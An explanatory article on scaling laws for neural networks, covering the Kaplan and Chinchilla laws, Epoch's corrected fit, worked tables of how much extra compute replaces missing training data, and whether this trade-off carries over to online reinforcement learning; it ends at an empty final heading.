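# Trading Data for Compute in Neural Scaling Laws, and Whether the Trade-off Holds in Online Reinforcement Learning

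## What it means to trade data for compute

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until its answers on training examples improve. The scale of a training run depends on the size of the network, the amount of data, and the amount of arithmetic, or compute. Trading data for compute means reaching the same performance with fewer examples by doing more arithmetic. The trade matters when examples are harder to get than computer time. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) mentions medical images that experts must label, physics problems that need a computationally demanding solver run for each example, and reinforcement learning, where every step of an agent's experience must be collected.

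Most of what researchers know about the trade comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict performance from model size, data and compute. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to forecast how a large run will perform before starting it. The best-known of these formulas are for language models, which learn from text that already exists. It is much less clear that the same trade is possible for an agent that collects its own data while it learns.

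### The quantities involved

For a language model, data means tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up a text. The model predicts each next token, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers usually report the loss on text kept out of training. This loss never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

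Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual estimate for a transformer, the standard design of language model. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs

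C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

D in that formula is the number of tokens the model processes. If the model goes through its text once, D is also the number of tokens in the dataset. A second pass doubles the compute but leaves the dataset the same size. Bryant and Liu therefore use separate symbols for tokens processed and unique tokens. The distinction matters for saving data because only unique examples are scarce.

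In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies another by a corresponding fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data are plentiful, a language model's loss is proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls, and the coefficients, which multiply the power-law terms, determine where the curve sits. Both are estimated by fitting a formula to training runs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents need not be universal and that even the shape of the formula may be an artifact of the fitting, so extrapolating far beyond those runs calls for caution.

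### Splitting a budget and replacing data

People often confuse two questions about data and compute. The first is how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND, so doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The loss is lowest at some split between a very large model trained on little data and a very small model trained on a lot. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) briefly derives this split. As the budget grows, the best model size and the best amount of data each follow a power law in compute, and they grow at the same rate only if their exponents in the loss formula are equal. Kaplan's 2020 law and the 2022 Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues differ on whether the two grow at the same rate.

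The other question is how much extra compute it takes to recover the original performance when some of the data are missing. Both questions involve a larger model and less data, which is probably why they get confused. But if the model grows only as fast as the data shrink, compute stays constant and, past the best split between model size and data, the loss gets worse. To hold the loss steady, the model must grow faster than the data shrink, which increases compute.

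A made-up law with easy numbers shows the pattern. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss equals 1/N + 1/D in some arbitrary units, and that compute is simply N times D. Every combination for which 1/N + 1/D comes to 1 then gives the same performance:

| Data (D) | Model size (N) | Compute | Compute relative to the cheapest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
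| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 12.1 | 3.03 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 102 | 25.5 |

These rows are points on a fixed-performance curve. With data on the horizontal axis and compute on the vertical, the curve is shaped like a lopsided valley. Its lowest point, at 2 units of data, is the compute-optimal way to reach this performance. Hoffmann and colleagues drew the real equivalent for language models, where their line of best splits crosses each equal-loss contour at the point with the fewest FLOPs. The budget question is about finding the lowest point, and the replacement question is about how much compute rises away from it.

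To the right of the bottom of the curve, a run uses more data and more compute, and the only gain is a smaller model that takes less compute to run afterwards. To the left, a run saves data by using more compute, which is the trade itself. Saving a quarter of the data takes only 12.5 percent more compute, but the compute needed then climbs steeply, and saving 45 percent takes three times the compute needed at the bottom. At 1 unit of data, the data floor, the term 1/D alone uses up all the loss that the target allows, so no model is large enough to reach the target.

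In practice, extra compute may stop helping sooner. Bryant and Liu point out that a model far too large for its dataset overfits, meaning it memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. In their proposed formula, each amount of data has a best model size, and beyond that size the loss rises even with unlimited compute.

### A larger model, or more updates

Under the made-up law, the only way to use more compute to save data is to enlarge the model. Kaplan and colleagues found that their larger language models reached a given loss after fewer tokens than their smaller ones did. A larger model uses more compute per token because each token passes through more parameters.

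The alternative is to keep the model as it is and train it more on the same data. Training proceeds by updates, each a small adjustment of the parameters based on a batch of examples, and a developer can use the same example in many updates. Compute is then 6ND multiplied by the number of passes through the data. Each additional pass helps less than the one before. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small language models for up to 16 passes and found that repetition eventually raises the loss, and does so sooner when the model is large and the dataset small. A developer who is short of data therefore can't push both methods to their limits at once.

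### An agent that makes its own data

In reinforcement learning (RL), a network learns from rewards. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used several games, including StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter. The agent is a network that takes in the current picture of the game and chooses an action, such as a move or a shot. It earns a reward of 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An episode is one play of the game, which ends when the agent finishes the level or an enemy destroys it. The agent starts out playing more or less at random. The training program records what happened, updates the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and repeats the cycle with the new version. In online RL, the agent gathers data by acting as it trains, as it does here.

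In online reinforcement learning, the unit of data is an environment interaction, one step of acting and observing. Hilton and colleagues gave their StarPilot agents 200 million of them. Researchers track the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, instead of a loss. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which the factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86.

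The compute formula also needs a small change because StarPilot agents use convolutional networks. These apply the same parameters at many places in an image, so counting six operations per parameter would greatly underestimate compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead measure model size by M, the training FLOPs per observation, and write C = MD.

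Return is awkward to fit with a power law because a smooth gain in ability can show up as a jump in the score. Hilton and colleagues note that a StarPilot agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Most scaling studies in RL therefore start by finding a substitute for return.

The algorithm determines how an RL agent can use extra compute to save data. On-policy methods learn only from what the agent has done under its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Off-policy methods can also learn from older experience, stored in a replay buffer. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter of its introductory course on RL, rates Q-learning, an off-policy family, as less stable but much more sample-efficient when it works, because it reuses data better. An on-policy method can make at most a few updates on each batch before discarding it, so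 its main way to save data is to use a larger model. An off-policy method can also raise its updates-to-data (UTD) ratio, the number of updates per interaction. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) treat compute as proportional to UTD ratio times model size times data, where the UTD ratio is the counterpart of the number of passes through a text. They add that extra updates lengthen training because they must happen one after another, while a larger model mostly adds work that a chip can do in parallel.

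"Online" and "on-policy" are easy to confuse. An off-policy agent is usually still online, because it keeps acting and adding to its stored data during training. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training is doing offline RL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts that term to prevent this confusion.

### Why the agent's data are different

A language model's training text exists regardless of what the model does, but an online reinforcement learning agent generates its data through its own behaviour. A StarPilot agent that dies in the first seconds of a level has no data from later in the level, and more updates on the data it has won't provide the missing data. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster-level program and gets a reward only at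 the end of each game. The beginner loses every time, so every record carries the same reward, all actions look equally bad, and no amount of compute can help it learn from that data which actions are better.

The data also change as the agent improves. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason why RL may follow its own scaling laws, since supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples. Older data describe situations that a better agent no longer gets into. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) connects the shift to a kind of overfitting, in which a network fits its stored experience well and then misjudges the situations that its new behaviour leads to. But if extra compute makes an agent competent earlier, its next million interactions will probably be more instructive than a clumsy agent's, which could make the trade more favourable.

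Collecting data by trial and error in the real world can be expensive or dangerous in robotics, healthcare or driving, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes. In a simulator, collecting data takes compute to run the game. Hilton and colleagues express the compute for one environment step as the size of a model that would take the same compute to run. In the made-up law, suppose that each interaction takes as much compute as running a model of size 2. The point that used the least compute before, with 2 units of data and a model of size 2, now uses (2 + 2) × 2 = 8. A model of size 3 with 1.5 units of data uses (3 + 2) × 1.5 = 7.5. When the simulator takes a lot of compute, using a larger model and fewer interactions therefore saves compute as well as data, up to a point.

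### Three senses of carrying over

Whether the trade-off from language models holds in online RL depends on what "holds" means. The weakest claim is that the same form of law applies, with one power-law term for model size and another for data. For a given level of performance, such a law implies a point of least compute and a minimum amount of data. Hilton and colleagues found a law of essentially Kaplan's form across their games, after replacing the return with their own performance measure. Rybkin and colleagues studied off-policy agents and argue that these need a different formula, though theirs also implies a minimum amount of data. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups varied compute, since Hilton's changed the size of the model, while Rybkin's held it fixed and changed the number of updates per interaction.

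A stronger claim is that the exponents are similar, so that the best model size, for example, grows about as fast with compute for a game-playing agent as for a language model. Hilton and colleagues measured exponents for that growth between roughly 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the language-model values. They considered their evidence inconclusive about whether careful measurement would give 0.5 everywhere.

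For anyone short of data, the most important claim is that the exchange rate is similar, so that a given saving of data takes about as much extra compute in one domain as in the other. Similar exponents only partly support this claim. As long as compute is just model size times data, the exponents fix the exchange rate in percentages. If either term of the made-up law is multiplied by a thousand, using a quarter less data than at the point that minimizes compute still takes 12.5 percent more compute. The coefficients determine how many interactions and FLOPs those percentages stand for, and in RL they vary enormously. Hilton and colleagues found very similar exponents for the video game Dota 2 and for a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, yet a model of the same size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient.

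## The first language-model laws, 2020

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws on 23 January 2020. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had already reported power laws for data and model size in many applications. It found that the dataset should grow faster than the model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that for language the dataset can grow more slowly.

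Nearly all their models were transformers, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token, because the trends were much cleaner without them. The training text, WebText2, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. It had 20 million documents containing 22.9 billion tokens, and the team held back 660 million tokens for testing. A standard run made 250,000 updates, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the text. Only the largest models showed any hint of overfitting, so the team treated the full dataset as practically unlimited. To study the effect of scarce text, they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

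### Model size and dataset size

Those runs gave a joint law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and a dataset of D tokens:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.5 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 8 percent. Inside the brackets, the term with N is the penalty for too few parameters, and D_c / D is the penalty for too little text. With unlimited text, only the model-size penalty remains, and the loss is (N_c / N)^0.076. With an unlimited model, it is (D_c / D)^0.103. N_c and D_c depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

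The loss stays fixed only if the sum inside the brackets does, so the fixed-performance curve has the same form as the made-up law 1/N + 1/D = 1, except that N has an exponent of 0.74. With the printed constants, the data floor at a loss of 2.5 is about 2.5 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 4.8 billion tokens to reach that loss, and one with 10 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes the team trained, would need 2.7 billion. A model with fewer than about 370 million parameters can't reach a loss of 2.5, however much text it trains on.

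This law leaves out compute, because Kaplan and colleagues trained each model until its test loss stopped improving, however many passes over the dataset that took. They report that the law fits poorly for the smallest datasets, where one pass takes only 40 updates. They also did not tune regularization, so a better-tuned model might reach the same loss with less text.

The outer exponent, α_D, makes the two penalties interact, so that extra text lowers the loss more for a large model than for a small one. Later formulas left out this interaction, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found it throughout a grid of 404 training runs. Putting an outer exponent back into the Chinchilla formula reduced its prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

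### Spending data to save time

Kaplan and colleagues' other law uses the number of updates instead of the number of tokens. Converting between the two requires the batch size, which is the amount of data in each update. Updates run one after another, but many chips can share the work of one batch, so developers who want to finish training sooner use bigger batches.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this stops paying. Each update follows an estimate, made from the batch, of the change in the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. With a tiny batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the update almost twice as useful. With a huge batch the estimate is already close to exact, and doubling the batch wastes nearly all the extra arithmetic. For training to any fixed level of performance they found

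(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of updates, E is the number of examples processed, and S_min and E_min are the fewest of each that could possibly do the job. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum of both. With a batch a tenth as large, the run processes only 10 percent more examples than the minimum but makes 11 times the minimum number of updates. With a batch twice the critical size, it processes three times the minimum number of examples and makes 1.5 times the minimum number of updates.

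Training with larger batches can finish sooner, but it uses more data and more compute, which rise in proportion because the model stays the same. Enlarging the model, by contrast, takes more compute but saves data. The trade-off between batch size and training time also exists in reinforcement learning. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of time steps for an agent playing Dota 2.

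Kaplan and colleagues fitted the critical batch size as B_crit = B_* / L^(1/α_B), where L is the loss, B_* ≈ 2 × 10⁸ tokens and α_B ≈ 0.21. The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent. They measured it on two model sizes and concluded that it depends on the loss and not on model size.

Later measurements mostly agree that model size has little effect on critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, restarted training from saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using various batch sizes, and got similar curves for both. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that with the amount of text held fixed, critical batch size grew only as model size to the power 0.087. Kaplan's rule predicts faster growth, since a larger model should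 reach a lower loss on the same text and so have a clearly larger critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues think the amount of training data drives critical batch size.

Measuring the critical size directly takes many runs, so developers often estimate it from the gradient noise scale, a ratio of noise to signal in the updates. Across more than 400 runs, Aach, Wang and colleagues (*OpenGNS*, 2026) found that this ratio, too, is roughly the same for large and small models at equal loss, but that it underestimates the critical size for language models. Merrill and colleagues put the underestimate at several orders of magnitude. The 2020 law avoids this problem because Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical size directly.

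### What a model ten times larger saves

The law in model size and training steps is

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S

with α_N = 0.077, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³, α_S = 0.76 and S_c = 2.1 × 10³. The term with N is the loss that a model of that size would end up with after unlimited training on fresh text. The term with S_min is how far the run still is from that level. S_min is the number of updates the run would have needed with very large batches, which lets runs with different batch sizes share one formula.

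A model with 100 million parameters levels off at a loss of 2.80 if trained long enough. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the run which reaches a given loss with the least compute stops about 10 percent above the model's final loss. For this model, that means stopping at 3.09, after roughly 11,000 updates. A model with a billion parameters levels off at 2.35, so it reaches 3.09 while still 0.74 above its final loss, compared with 0.28 for the smaller model, and needs only about 3,100 updates. If the critical batch size depends only on the loss, both models use the same batch size, so the larger one needs 28 percent of the data. Each token takes ten times the compute, so total compute rises by a factor of 2.8.

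This is what Kaplan and colleagues mean when they say that larger models are more sample-efficient. In their own runs, the largest models needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest to reach the same loss. The general formula in their appendix gives the rest of the curve:

| Model size relative to compute-optimal | Data needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
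| 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 16 |

Near the compute optimum, a large saving in data takes little extra compute. Using 45 percent less data takes 20 percent more compute here, compared with three times the compute under the made-up law. This is because a compute-optimal run stops when its loss is already close to the lowest the model would eventually reach. A larger model lowers that eventual loss only slightly, but the gap between it and the target loss was small, so the gap grows by a large percentage and the model needs much less data to reach the target.

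Kaplan and colleagues saw uses for models both smaller and larger than the optimum, since a smaller one takes less compute to run and a larger one finishes training in fewer steps if enough chips are available. They also thought that most researchers of the time wasted compute by training small models until the loss was within about 2 percent of its final level. They estimated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped within about 10 percent of its own final loss, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute and 7.7 times fewer updates, and therefore with less data.

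The bottom rows of the table are less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues warn against using the formula for very large models, because it describes learning curves only after an unsettled early phase, and such models could reach the target before that phase ends. The formula also has no term for the part of language that nobody can predict, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as models grow. The team knew that the trends must level off somewhere but had seen no sign of it.

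### Splitting a larger budget

The same law implies that most of a growing compute budget should go into a larger model. Lowering the loss by 1 percent with the least compute takes about 14 percent more parameters, 5 percent larger batches and 1 percent more updates. When Kaplan and colleagues measured the best model size directly, it grew as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for data. Ten times the compute therefore gives a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens can go into larger batches, so the number of training steps hardly increases.

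The two laws contradict each other at large enough scale. Under the joint law, data must grow as compute to the power 0.54 to avoid overfitting, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires 12 times the data. The compute-efficient recipe increases data only 3.5 times. At some scale, the recipe therefore predicts a lower loss than is possible under the joint law with so little text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at about 10²⁴ FLOPs and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and concluded that their laws must break down there or earlier. They also guessed that laws of the same form would hold beyond language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, soon found nearly the same exponent for the best model size in images, video and mathematics, and Hilton and colleagues later fitted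 a law of this form to game-playing agents.

OpenAI applied the allocation result to GPT-3 within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, cites the result as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's study but trained on only 2.3 times as many tokens as a standard run there. A smaller version with about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an older language model about a tenth of its size. OpenAI didn't follow the result fully, however. The constants Kaplan and colleagues published imply that GPT-3's compute should have gone into a model with roughly 300 billion parameters trained on about 150 billion tokens, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss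 continued to follow the power law in compute over two further orders of magnitude, with only small deviations.

Hoffmann and colleagues list three models that other developers built after GPT-3, with 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Model size had tripled while the amount of training text had barely changed. In 2022 they concluded that these models were far too large for their data, and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

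## The Chinchilla law and the trade-off it implies, 2022 to 2026

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run went through its text more than once.

### Three estimates of the best split

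One estimate came from training curves. The team trained models of a range of sizes, four times each, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest, and found the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best model size and the best number of training tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50.

Hoffmann et al. also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run used the whole budget. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the matching number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

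Their remaining estimate was a formula for the final loss of every run:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The Chinchilla law gives a language model's loss as L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss due to the unpredictable part of the text, which Kaplan's 2020 laws left out. A / N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. If compute is 6ND, the lowest loss for a given compute budget comes from increasing N in proportion to compute^(β/(α + β)) and D in proportion to compute^(α/(α + β)). In the Chinchilla fit, these exponents were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

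On all three estimates, as compute increases, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as many tokens, whereas the 2020 recipe put most of the increase into the model. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule of thumb. A model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was.

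### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens using 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. According to the new estimates, the best model for that much compute had between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. To compare with Gopher, DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

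Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent and did worse on only four. It also takes much less compute to run because it has a quarter as many parameters.

The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla used a different optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes), and its mix of text and way of splitting text into tokens were slightly different. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test passages, so they put more weight on tests where this is less of a concern. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and none at intermediate scales. But the result was in the direction they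 had predicted, by a wide margin.

### Why the 2020 answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. Developers usually lower it during a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan's team used one 130-billion-token schedule for every model and took the results of shorter runs from intermediate points. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length. Training on less data therefore looked worse than it was, which probably made long runs look best at every compute budget and left little room for data to grow with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues add that many of the 2020 models had under 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had over 500 million.

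Later work found that the way researchers count parameters was another cause of the disagreement. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, report that when Pearce and Song put these parameters back, the fitted exponent for model size rose from 0.135 to 0.366. This change is enough to account for the disagreement. With a data exponent of 0.366, the value in the best current fit to the Chinchilla runs, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 (Kaplan's figure) if the size exponent is 0.135, and to the power 0.50 if it is 0.366.

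Tuning also matters more for small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested this on models of 4 million to 268 million parameters by trying different numbers of training settings at each size. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16, the results were too noisy to fit reliably. With 256, a law of the Chinchilla form appeared even among the smallest models and predicted the results of the larger ones well.

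### Epoch's corrected fit

Calculating the exchange rate between data and compute takes the whole formula, with its constants, and the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each point. They refitted the formula to 240 of them and got:

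L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Two mistakes spoiled the original fit. The paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stopping also explains why the paper reported such narrow ranges for its exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range as narrow as 0.454 to 0.455 would have required about 600,000 training runs.

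The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and with the team's two other estimates. The corrected constants give about 20, which strengthens the main result. The correction also greatly reduces the estimated compute needed to make up for having less data. Matching Chinchilla's loss with half its data would take 90 percent more compute under the unrounded original constants, but only 22 percent more under the corrected ones.

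The corrected fit puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.974. It implies that a model with the best split would reach 2.00 with about half of Gopher's compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared the 2020 and 2022 laws more generally in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss possible under the 2020 law, then worked out how much compute the 2022 law needs to reach the same loss. Switching from the older split to the newer one cut compute by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and by a factor of 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The saving grows with scale because the two splits differ more at larger budgets.

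### Tests of the 20-to-1 ratio

The ratio of 20 has held up well under testing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts listed in the 2022 paper differ from those implied by the listed model designs, by as much as 15 percent for some models. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got a best ratio of about 20 each time. Then they distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same constant changed the ratio but left it the same at every compute budget, and random noise mostly made the estimate less certain. Adding a constant to every count distorted the fit more, because it changed small models proportionally more than large ones. Depending on the constant, the fitted size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio rose or fell as the budget grew.

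The method of fitting parabolas at fixed compute has proved less reliable, although many leading labs use it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data, unless the two exponents are equal. The true loss curve is asymmetric, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola is in the wrong place. The method also gives errors when the tested model sizes aren't centred on the best one. On the runs that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent compared with fitting the whole formula.

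That 60 percent error would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute, about $1.4 million, in a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The compute needed changes little near the best split, so even a large error in the ratio adds little to it.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain at very large scale. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also cite a DeepSeek study in which better-quality text lowered the best ratio.

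### Matching Chinchilla with less data

The corrected formula gives a fixed-performance curve for Chinchilla. At that model's size and data, the penalties are 0.0815 for limited model size and 0.0752 for limited data. Adding the unavoidable loss of 1.8172 gives a total of about 1.974. Any run with the same loss must have penalties that sum to 0.1567.

Suppose that a developer has only half the data, 700 billion tokens. Halving D multiplies the data penalty by 2^0.3658, or 1.289, which takes it from 0.0752 to 0.0969. That leaves 0.0598 for the model-size penalty, down from 0.0815. To shrink the penalty that much, the model must be larger by a factor of (0.0815 / 0.0598)^(1/0.3478), or about 2.44. The run uses 2.44 times the parameters and half the tokens, so compute rises by a factor of 1.22. Other amounts of data work the same way:

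| Data relative to Chinchilla | Tokens | Parameters | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 trillion | 41 billion | 1.17 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.05 trillion | 95 billion | 1.02 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.22 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 350 billion | 1.04 trillion | 3.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 280 billion | 3.4 trillion | 9.6 | 0.08 |
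| 0.134 | 188 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

Matching Chinchilla's loss with a quarter less data takes 2 percent more compute. Halving the data takes 22 percent more. Cutting it by three quarters takes 3.7 times the compute and a model 15 times as large, with more than a trillion parameters. Below about 13 percent of Chinchilla's data, no model is large enough to match its loss.

Between 2020 and 2022, most developers trained on 300 billion tokens, 21 percent of Chinchilla's data. According to the formula, matching Chinchilla with that much text would take nearly seven times its compute and a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, four times the size of the largest they built.

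Using more data than Chinchilla did also raises compute. A model of 41 billion parameters trained on twice the data would match Chinchilla but use 17 percent more compute. Many developers now choose to do this to get a smaller model, and they go much further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected formula, a model of about 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 learned from different text, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a developer will use more than five times the training compute to get a model a quarter of the size.

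The corrected 2022 law trades data for compute at nearly the same rate as Kaplan's 2020 compute law, although the two disagree about how to divide a growing budget between model size and data. Starting from the compute-optimal point, a model ten times larger needs 28 percent of the data to reach the same loss under the 2020 law and 29 percent under the 2022 law, so compute rises by a factor of just under three in both cases. A model 100 times larger needs 16 percent and 19 percent, respectively.

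### Where the data floor comes from

The avoidable loss, R, is the loss above E, and it equals the model-size penalty plus the data penalty.

At the compute-optimal point, making the model 1 percent larger must lower the loss by exactly as much as adding 1 percent more data. Both changes raise compute by 1 percent, so if one of them lowered the loss more, the developer could improve the model by shifting compute towards it. Making N 1 percent larger lowers the model-size penalty by α percent of itself, and adding 1 percent to D lowers the data penalty by β percent of itself. So at the optimum

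α × (model-size penalty) = β × (data penalty)

Since the penalties add up to R, the data penalty at the optimum is R × α/(α + β).

At the floor, the model is so large that its penalty has vanished, and the data penalty alone equals R. Between the optimum and the floor, the data penalty therefore grows by a factor of (α + β)/α. The penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, so

D_floor / D_optimal = (α / (α + β))^(1/β)

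If both exponents are 1/3, the right-hand side is (1/2)³, or one eighth. With Epoch's exponents it is 14.0 percent. The compute-optimal way to reach Chinchilla's loss uses 1.34 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Chinchilla used, and 14.0 percent of that is the 188 billion tokens in the last row of the table. Under the made-up law with exponents of 1, the floor is half the compute-optimal data, so saving data is much harder under that law than it is for language models.

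The formula does not contain A, B, E or the target loss, so the floor is the same fraction of the compute-optimal data for a weak model as for a strong one. In tokens, however, halving the avoidable loss raises the floor by a factor of 6.7.

Because E drops out, the fraction is also more reliable than the other quantities in the law. E is hard to estimate. When *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs each, the estimates of E varied widely, although every fit was good near the data. Estimates of the exponents are more stable. Epoch puts the standard error of each at about 0.02, and changing both by that much, in any combination of directions, keeps the floor between about 12 and 16 percent.

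### How far the curve can be trusted

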